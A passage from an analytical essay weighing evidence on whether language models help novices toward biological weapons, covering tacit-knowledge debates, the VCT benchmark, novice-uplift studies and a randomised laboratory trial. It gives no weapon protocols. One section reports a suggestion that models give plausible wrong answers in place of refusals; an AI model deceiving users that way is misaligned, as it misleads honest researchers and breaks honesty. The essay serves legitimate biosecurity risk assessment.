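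A later American project, the Nth Country Experiment, tested what outsiders could do with published information alone. As Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes, Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them for a credible design. The project was in effect a very long exam on the planning step. Building a weapon requires more than a paper design, and the Soviet and British experience gives an idea of how much more.

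For biological weapons, the main historical case comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that a lack of expertise, and of the conditions for using it, has held programmes back more than a lack of materials or documents. By her account, the Soviet programme cost an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years and still achieved much less than that sum suggests. Her more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other plants had to produce. The plants received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff couldn't make the weapons until the designers came to work beside them. One plant took five years, partly because the process had to suit different equipment and local conditions.

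This is good evidence that documents weren't enough, even for trained staff with state support. It is weaker evidence about AI models because models, unlike documents, can answer questions. The visiting designers presumably showed the plant's staff how to do the work and explained why it kept going wrong. A model can't demonstrate the work but may be able to provide some of the explanation, and the Soviet cases don't show how much each kind of help contributed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a model's instructions are still explicit information, which doesn't give users laboratory skills, and that users without a background in the field can't tell whether the instructions are correct.

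According to Hindustan Times, she has since called this difficulty a paradox of uplift, meaning that people who need a model's help won't know when the help is bad. The problem is real, but I would not call it a paradox in the strict sense, since people can often check advice by trying it. Someone who can't write software can usually see whether a program runs. In a laboratory, checking is slower and uses up materials, and a failed experiment may not show which piece of advice was wrong.

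The history also gives some support to each of the two models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that each stage of development calls for different skills, and that weapons programmes have failed at intermediate stages. If the skills really are separate, a group could be good at one stage and bad at another, which is close to the product model. But in her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she attributes much of the trouble to management, work organisation and secrecy, which affect every stage at once. A badly run group will then tend to fail at every stage, and help with one won't be enough. By her account, this happened to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological programme failed at every stage even though the cult had money and trained specialists. Aum is only one group, though, and the truth is probably somewhere between the two models.

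There is less historical support for the idea that tacit knowledge is an absolute barrier. The Soviet Union and Britain both built nuclear weapons, and Livermore learned to make working ones. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly.

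Both models assume that failure at a step ends the attempt. If a lack of skill mostly causes delay instead, attackers can try again, and their chance of success depends on how many tries they get. With a 0.3 chance of producing the weapon on each try, three independent tries give a 66% chance of at least one success. In the product model, this would raise the overall chance from 0.6% to 1.3%. But the tries are independent only if the attackers change something between them. A novice who keeps making the same unnoticed mistake will fail all three times. Good troubleshooting advice could help attackers find and correct such mistakes between tries, which is the best reason to take a high VCT score seriously as a sign of danger.

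Tacit knowledge also becomes less important as tools improve. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. Each laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some tacit knowledge in the life sciences. The historical cases therefore probably overstate how much of a barrier the need for tacit knowledge is today, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

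### The reply from RAND

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, writing for the research organisation RAND, dispute the argument from tacit knowledge. They argue that safety assessments that rely on this argument may create a false sense of security. They think so-called tacit knowledge can be broken down into smaller capabilities, each of which a language model can describe in words.

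Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which reviews the RAND paper, he had no real scientific training and learned from material he found online. He also had to choose between alternatives and solve problems that his instructions didn't cover. Brent and McKelvey consider making the explosives more complex than hands-on laboratory work with animal viruses.

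The case shows that one determined person without a teacher can complete a difficult technical project. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people who try and give up rarely become case studies. A success would look just as impressive whether one in 200 such people succeeded or one in two. Explosives also differ from living organisms, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers unusually sensitive to handling and to their surroundings. The person in this case worked without a language model, so the case is better evidence of how high the risk already was than of how much a model adds to it.

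Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus in the laboratory, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. This is closer to a real task than separate exam questions are, because the model has to guide someone from one stage to the next. But the researchers judged the accuracy themselves, and no novice tried to follow the guidance. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later analysed conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice. One possible explanation for the difference is that researchers who know a subject ask better questions about it.

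Part of the dispute is over what "tacit knowledge" means. For Brent and McKelvey, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words, so every tip a model can state is evidence against a tacit-knowledge barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this definition too narrow because it leaves out what people can't state and what only a team knows. Neither a definition nor a conversation with a chatbot can settle the useful question of whether, and how often, someone with every tip that could be written down would still fail.

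Brent and McKelvey make a more persuasive complaint about benchmarks in the June 2025 version of their paper, where they object that existing tests overlook help for people who are already skilled. Suppose a trained biologist has chances of 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 at the four steps, or about 11% overall. Raising planning from 0.5 to 0.8 gives about 18%. That is only 1.6 times the original chance, compared with four times for the novice, but the increase is almost 7 percentage points, compared with the novice's 1.8. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and very few people in either group want to hurt anyone. It therefore isn't obvious which group adds more to the total risk, and a benchmark score alone can't distinguish between them.

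### The reply from SecureBio

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. Their objection is that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette, the tool that laboratories use to measure out small volumes of liquid, to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They put the skills in order of how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
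|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers less protection than people think. To show that many people acquire such skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition, each year.

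Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most degree students learn it from teachers in a working laboratory, and someone hiding a weapons project has neither. The table accounts for this only in its first row, where learning without supervision takes weeks instead of days. If the same ratio applied to the lower rows, skills listed as taking months could take years. The seven authors also based their estimates on their own experience, about 60 years combined, rather than on timing novices.

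The two sides disagree mainly about what an attacker needs, and less about the skills themselves. Adapting a process to a new site took the Soviet plants years, and Jia and colleagues also say it takes months to years. But those plants had to produce a military weapon in quantity. Jia and colleagues assume a much less demanding goal, for which an attacker might never need the skills in the last two rows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that an agent in a laboratory isn't yet a weapon, and that the later stages need skills of their own. Evidence from state programmes can't settle this, because states rarely aimed for the minimum needed to cause harm.

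If Jia and colleagues are right, VCT, which comes from the same organisation, becomes harder to interpret. SecureBio wrote it to cover the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. Many of its questions therefore test skills near the bottom of the table, which take years to learn. A model that scores well on VCT may give an attacker who needs those skills help that is very hard to get elsewhere. But if an attacker needs only the basic skills, VCT tests for help they could do without, and it matters more whether a model helps people learn the basics faster.

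The possible uplift is also smaller if people can learn the basics without a model. Someone who could learn them in ten weeks from videos and manuals can save at most ten weeks by using one. The danger would be greater than sceptics believe, but it would have existed before the models, and higher VCT scores would do little to change it.

### Whether written questions can capture tacit knowledge

SecureBio describes VCT as an attempt at "quantifying the tacit", although anything that fits into a written question with an answer key is by definition explicit. The description makes more sense when the three kinds of tacit knowledge are considered separately.

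VCT probably captures weak tacit knowledge quite well. A virologist may know from experience why a certain procedure tends to fail but have had no reason to write it down until the question writers provided one. If SecureBio is right that the pieces are scattered across models' training text, the knowledge is explicit for the model even though it is tacit for any one virologist, who hasn't read all of that text. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise lists substituting for "previously tacit knowledge" among the things language models can do.

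A model can provide some communal knowledge. Researchers often get unstuck by asking several colleagues, and a model that combines the views of many specialists can replace some of those conversations. But it lacks what one team has learned about its own equipment and routines unless someone supplies that information. A VCT question includes the details that matter, so this limitation doesn't arise.

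Expert-question benchmarks leave out almost all somatic knowledge, the physical skill people gain through practice. A question can show a picture of a failed experiment and ask which mistake caused it, and a good answer may tell the person what to practise, but neither tests whether anyone can then do it properly. The score is therefore most informative about danger when a novice has enough manual skill but can't diagnose what went wrong.

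Whoever writes a question also does some of the diagnosis for the examinee, by noticing that something is wrong, choosing the relevant observations and describing them in a virologist's vocabulary. A novice may overlook the important detail, or report it so vaguely that no adviser could help. SecureBio concedes that asking such questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring people to the point where they need an expert. A model can also ask follow-up questions, which would recover some of the missing details. VCT gives no credit for follow-up questions, so in that respect the score may understate how helpful the model is.

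Suppose a novice notices and properly describes a problem half the time, and carries out correct advice successfully 60% of the time. With an adviser who is right in 22% of cases, the virologists' average on VCT, the novice would solve about 7% of problems. With one who is right in 56% of cases, the novice would solve about 17%, which is two and a half times as many but still leaves most problems unsolved. If the novice noticed no problems at all, neither adviser would be of any use, though their VCT scores would be unchanged.

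Olvera calls it an open question whether tests like VCT capture enough tacit knowledge to predict what happens in practice. One way to find out would be to have novices run harmless experiments and describe their failures to a model, then have an expert describe the same failures to the same model. If the model diagnosed both sets about equally well, the wording of VCT's questions would matter little. If it did much worse with the novices' descriptions, part of its VCT score would be due to how experts worded the questions.

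## Whether people using a model do as well as the model alone

Specialists write benchmark questions, so a model that scores 40% may help an ordinary user much less than readers would expect from its score. The user may leave out details, ask for the wrong thing or believe a wrong answer. But users can also do better than the model alone by asking follow-up questions or comparing several models.

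Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. Professional testers work hard at it, while an ordinary user may not know it's needed.

### Novices with and without models

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, published a study of how much models from mid-2025 helped novices with eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. They compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet and with models working alone. They also had expert scores for four of the sets.

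Ten of the 57 novices, most with backgrounds in subjects like English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long task.

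People in the model condition could use OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, including a Google tool that searches the web and writes a research report. They had up to an hour and a half for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour they submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were.

Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on VCT, and 41.3% against 10.4% on a similar test about laboratory work with human pathogens. Across all the tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. These overall figures are adjusted for differences between people and questions, so they probably describe a typical person on a typical question. That would explain why 17% is lower than the model users' scores on both tests, since a few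 easy questions can raise a plain average.

### What the 4.16 means

The study's abstract states that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. The 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong:

odds = p/(1 − p)

At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.053, and at 17% they are 0.205, which is 3.9 times as high. The unrounded accuracies presumably give 4.16. To turn an odds ratio (OR) back into a ratio of accuracies, one also needs the accuracy without models, p₀:

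ratio of accuracies = OR/(1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) = 4.16/(0.95 + 0.05 × 4.16) ≈ 3.6

Novices with models were therefore about 3.5 times as accurate as novices without them. The study's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, or accuracy with models of between 12% and 27%.

The correction is small because right answers were rare. If novices without models had scored 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean that models raised their score to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. Readers can easily miss the distinction between higher odds and higher accuracy. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, for example, repeats that the assisted novices were "roughly 4x more accurate".

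The models clearly helped, whichever ratio one uses. But at 17% accuracy, a typical novice using some of the best models of the time still got about five questions in six wrong.

### How the novices compared with experts

Novices with models beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on VCT, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the human pathogen test. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology methods, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

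The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90. Extra time can't be the main reason the novices with models did well, because the novices without models had the same limit and scored 5.1% on VCT. Still, some experts would probably have done better with another hour.

The margins are also small for the number of answers. The study used 60 VCT questions, on which novices with models led the experts by five and a half points. Even if two of these novices answered each question, the standard error of their score would be about four points. By the same reasoning, neither of the other two gaps is clearly larger than chance would produce. All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the VCT lead. If each question had six statements and errors were independent, the novices would have judged about 81% of single statements correctly and the experts about 78%.

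I would therefore say that the novices did about as well as hurried experts, not that they outperformed experts. That is still remarkable for people who had mostly studied the humanities and social sciences.

### How they compared with the models alone

On several sets, the novices would have done better to submit a model's answer unchanged.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
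| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| HLE | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

HLE looks like an exception, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured questions. The evidence is weak. The study used only 18 HLE questions, so the novices' lead over the best model amounts to little more than one question. A few participants also found HLE questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting HLE answers early.

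The gap on the first two sets is harder to dismiss. Part of it may exist because participants couldn't know which model would do best and spread their questions across several. But participants also had hours to work and could search the web, while the models alone answered these questions from a single prompt.

Second-guessing probably accounts for some of the loss. According to the study's analysis of participants' notes, 83% tried to verify what a model had told them, and 52% were unsure which model's answer to trust. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The molecular biology test also uses all-or-nothing marking, so one bad change makes a right answer wrong. Under the same assumptions as for VCT, the drop from 49.2% to 25.3% corresponds to a drop from about 89% of statements right to 80%.

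Deferring to the model is a good strategy on a test where the model knows more than the user, but the user then repeats all the model's mistakes. The novices were bad at telling when an answer was wrong. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models.

The study also found that the models' safeguards against misuse rarely hindered participants. Scale AI's own summary reports that nearly 90% of participants indicated no meaningful barriers. The figure comes from an AI annotator that searched participants' notes for complaints about safeguards, but participants may have met barriers without mentioning them. The annotator also seems unreliable here, because it found signs of model refusals in the notes of 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no models to use.

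Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer might deter misuse better than a refusal, since a user who is refused knows to try elsewhere. This could work on people who can't spot wrong answers. It would also mislead honest researchers whose questions looked suspicious.

### Two long tasks with opposite results

Models made the largest difference on one of the coding tasks, which participants had up to five hours to complete. Those with models averaged 0.778 out of 1, and those without averaged 0.167. Only about 15 people did this task. The averages would result if seven of nine people with models passed and one of six without them did. If so, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Models also helped significantly with a second coding task, but everyone scored zero on a third, with or without a model.

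On the longest task, a virology design problem in six parts, models made no measurable difference. Participants with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, though again there were only about 15 people. The two groups tied on the first part, the group with models did better on one later part, and the group without them did better on three.

Before the virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper and up to two hours to read it. This probably removed much of what a model could have contributed. Models working alone weren't given the paper, but they had web access and consistently found the right literature. If participants hadn't been given the paper either, novices with a model might have been more likely to find it than novices with only a search engine. One participant without models wrote that an AI seemed less necessary here than on other tasks,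 because there was less information to find and summarise.

The explanation is reasonable but untested. To test it, the researchers would have to repeat the task without handing out the paper and see whether models then help. Two other problems affect only the comparison with models alone. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the models' average, and the instructions for human participants accidentally left out part of the last question. Both groups of novices were missing the same part, so the omission can't explain why they did about equally well.

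The virology result is therefore weak evidence that models can't help with long tasks, and better evidence that uplift depends on what people already have. A model may help someone who has the right document and time to read it only a little, and someone who doesn't know the document exists a lot, but its benchmark score is the same in both cases.

### A parallel from medicine

Novices in the biology study had the full question, written by an expert, and could paste it into a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have to describe the problem themselves. They asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling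 an ambulance.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group told to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. Compared with people using the models, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which made them about 1.4 times as likely to name one.

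The transcripts show how the models' knowledge got lost:

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talking with a person | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred mostly because people left out information the model needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

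The second loss was even larger. In about half, and possibly more, of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

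Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They compared the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions with users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. They then replaced the users with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but the scenarios they did well on weren't the ones real people did well on.

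The study shows that a model's own performance on a topic poorly predicts how well people do on that topic with its help. It tested only three models, so it can't show whether a model with a higher exam score would have helped people more. The data are also from late 2024, and the researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

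The medical study found no benefit from models, while the biology study found a large one. Several differences probably contributed. Most people know something about common illnesses, so the control group was hard to beat, whereas few people without biology training know why a virology experiment failed. The biology participants also had newer models and much more time. But they never had to notice a problem or describe it, and the medical results suggest that these steps matter a great deal. A novice in a real laboratory would have to do both, as the medical participants did, and might get less from a model than the 27.7% on VCT suggests.

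### Which way the score misleads

Whether a person does better or worse than the model depends largely on how well they can judge its answers. In a simple version, the person keeps asking until they get an answer they accept, and the answers are independent of each other. If they accept a right answer r times as readily as a wrong one, then:

odds that the final answer is right = odds that the model is right × r

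For a model that is right 40% of the time, the results are as follows:

| How readily the person accepts right answers compared with wrong ones | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| Half as readily | 25% |
| Equally | 40% |
| 1.2 times as readily | 44% |
| 5 times as readily | 77% |

In the medical study, the rise from 34.0% to 38.7% correct corresponds to an r of about 1.2. A person with that r gains almost nothing by asking again, and still has to describe the problem well enough to get a 40% chance of a correct answer. For most novices, a model's score is therefore more likely to overstate the help they get than to understate it.

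A specialist who can test an answer or see what is wrong with it could be in the bottom row. A benchmark that marks one answer to one prompt may considerably understate how useful the model is to that person. The 77% is somewhat optimistic, because a model often repeats the same mistake however many times one asks. A different model may not make that mistake, though. One novice in the biology study noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed on a virology question and looked elsewhere to find out which was right. On several task sets, novices with models also kept improving as they spent longer on a question, while those without models mostly did not.

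The biology study doesn't show the best that people could do with models. Its participants were novices paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Some had experience writing prompts, but few had much reason to work hard at getting good answers from the models. A scientist or an attacker who worked with models for months would have more practice and motivation.

But expertise alone doesn't guarantee that someone will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Skilled users with long experience are most likely to beat a model's score when they can quickly find out whether an answer works, which doctors usually can't do with a diagnosis.

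## Whether high scores carried over to laboratory work

Novices get many more written biology questions right with a model than without one, but in a laboratory they also have to handle cells and equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. The most direct test of whether high scores carry over to that work is a randomised trial from summer 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, gave one group of novices models and the internet and another group only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how many people from each group completed the core tasks.

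### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, so many already knew some biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the group with models and 76 to the internet-only group. Participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

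The five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. Every task used low-risk materials, and the tasks were designed not to form one continuous process.

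The organisers gave participants goals but no protocols. They had to work out how to do each task, which machines to use, and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from then checked whether it met a fixed standard.

People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Active Site chose the models partly for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of questions about cloning. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result. Everyone in both groups first had four hours of training in how to use models.

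The trial left out some steps an attacker would have to take, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants also couldn't study the tasks between sessions or ask other people for help. Someone with more time and fewer restrictions might do better, with or without a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, partly funded the study and had a representative on the advisory board. But Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants started, and settled the analysis before they learned who was in which group. That leaves little room for a funder's interests to influence the result.

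### What the participants completed

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
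| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but only the gap in cell culture came close to statistical significance. In that task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to test only whether models helped. A test that also allowed for the possibility that models made people less successful would give a P value of about 0.1.

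The evidence looks stronger when only the 128 people who attended nearly every session are counted. Among them, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but here it removed 13 from one group and 12 from the other, so it probably introduced little bias. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. Models therefore probably helped with cell culture. However, cell culture was only one of several tasks that Hong and colleagues tested, and they didn't adjust for the chance that one would look significant by luck.

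People with models also tended to get further on tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to last and the 21 leads aren't independent evidence. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

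The trial also provides some of the data needed to choose between the product model, in which steps succeed or fail independently, and the bottleneck model, in which the same people fail at everything. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the useful comparison is between cloning and virus production. Across both groups, nine people completed all three core tasks. The expected number was about four if success at cloning was independent of success at virus production, and about 21 if only general competence mattered.

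Failures therefore clustered somewhat in the same people, but much less than the bottleneck model implies. Some of the clustering must come from the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, since they had little chance of succeeding at either task. The product model seems the better approximation, at least for laboratory work, so help with one task would usually raise the chance of completing the whole sequence.

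### How the participants used the models

The participants used the models often, sending 23 prompts a day on average. But heavier users weren't clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to compare them. This comparison is weak evidence about whether models help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. This makes sense because skills like keeping cells free of contamination or judging whether they look healthy are easier to learn from video than from text. Only 60% of the model group ever uploaded an image, so the other 40% never got advice from a model based on images of their experiments.

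Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models came to think the models were helping less. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

In the internet-only group, 55% of novices managed cell culture with no teacher and no model. The organisers had expected it to be harder because people usually learn it from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' argument that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision. It also limits how much a model can add.

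### What a trial of this size could have missed

The main result doesn't prove that models had no effect, because the trial had limited statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. With 6.6% succeeding on the internet alone, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that about 12% succeed with models, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The chance was 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which would mean about 17% succeeding with models.

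Statistical power was low because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

The trial constrains the absolute effect of models more tightly than the relative effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. In percentage points, the interval runs from roughly nine points worse to six points better. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable a large share of novices to do this work in eight weeks, but weak evidence against a doubling from a low starting point. Under the product model, such a doubling would double the chance that a novice's whole attack succeeds.

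Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical analysis, which assumes that models affect different tasks to a similar degree and that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, even though the group with models did slightly worse on it, because the analysis also takes account of the tasks on which that group did better.

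A modest benefit of this size seems the most likely reading of the trial, but it deserves less weight than a planned result because the researchers decided on the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The main assumption of that analysis may also be wrong, since models seem to have helped with cell culture but not with cloning.

An earlier and much smaller trial is compatible with the same reading. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap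 at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot, because they include two faults that a written exam would probably not reveal. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and speak, but it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

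Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and trials will be too small. They are right that a trial should record where and why people fail. But Active Site's trial, which included a formal test, changed some experts' minds because its main result was a number they had made predictions about.

### What forecasters had expected

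The 77 forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted the trial's main result before it was known. Their median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with models as well. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Parry and colleagues break the forecasts down by group:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
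| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the most about this work, but their predictions were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. If experts do tend to overestimate novices, an expert who reads a model's good benchmark answer may also assume that a novice could act on it.

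The forecasters were more clearly wrong about success rates than about how much models would multiply them. They expected models to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's confidence interval. But they also expected a 27% success rate with models, a gain of 15 percentage points, and both figures are far outside the range consistent with the data.

Most of the forecasters changed their view of the danger little when they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it. A large effect would have changed their estimates more. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a trial with a fivefold improvement, and to 1.3% when they imagined one in which half of the novices succeeded with models.

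The forecast covers accidents as well as attacks, and attacks by trained people as well as by novices, so a fivefold improvement in the laboratory could only about double the total risk. If novices accounted for a third of the 0.3%, and that part rose fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would be 0.7%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with the product model.

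### Where the cloning attempts failed

The low success rate at cloning at first suggested that novices lacked manual skill. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then produced the right DNA, so 44 of the 56 appeared to have failed at the physical lab work.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that changes this picture. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The researchers therefore went through the participants' notebooks to see which pieces each person had actually used in their last attempt. Their counts imply the following outcomes for the whole group:

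| What happened at cloning | People with models |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the laboratory stage with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied a laboratory success rate of 21%. Among those who requested materials and failed, almost twice as many had an unworkable plan as a workable one.

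The transcripts contain a lot of wrong advice about choosing the pieces, even though one would expect a language model to be most useful there because the task can be done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that people with models requested materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

High benchmark scores therefore did not guarantee correct advice, even on a step that required no manual skill. The mistakes don't directly count against VCT, which leaves out general molecular biology. But Active Site had also selected the models for their scores on cloning questions, and the models still made these mistakes. One likely reason is that some participants, unlike the writers of benchmark questions, gave the models too little information. Others may have ignored good advice, so the models' mistakes may not explain all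 31 unworkable plans.

The reanalysis doesn't fully explain why the two groups did equally well, because the table covers only people with models. Fourteen people in the internet-only group completed the cloning task, and they had to choose the pieces too. To measure how much bad advice hurt the model group, we would need to know how many people in the internet-only group also started lab work with an unworkable plan.

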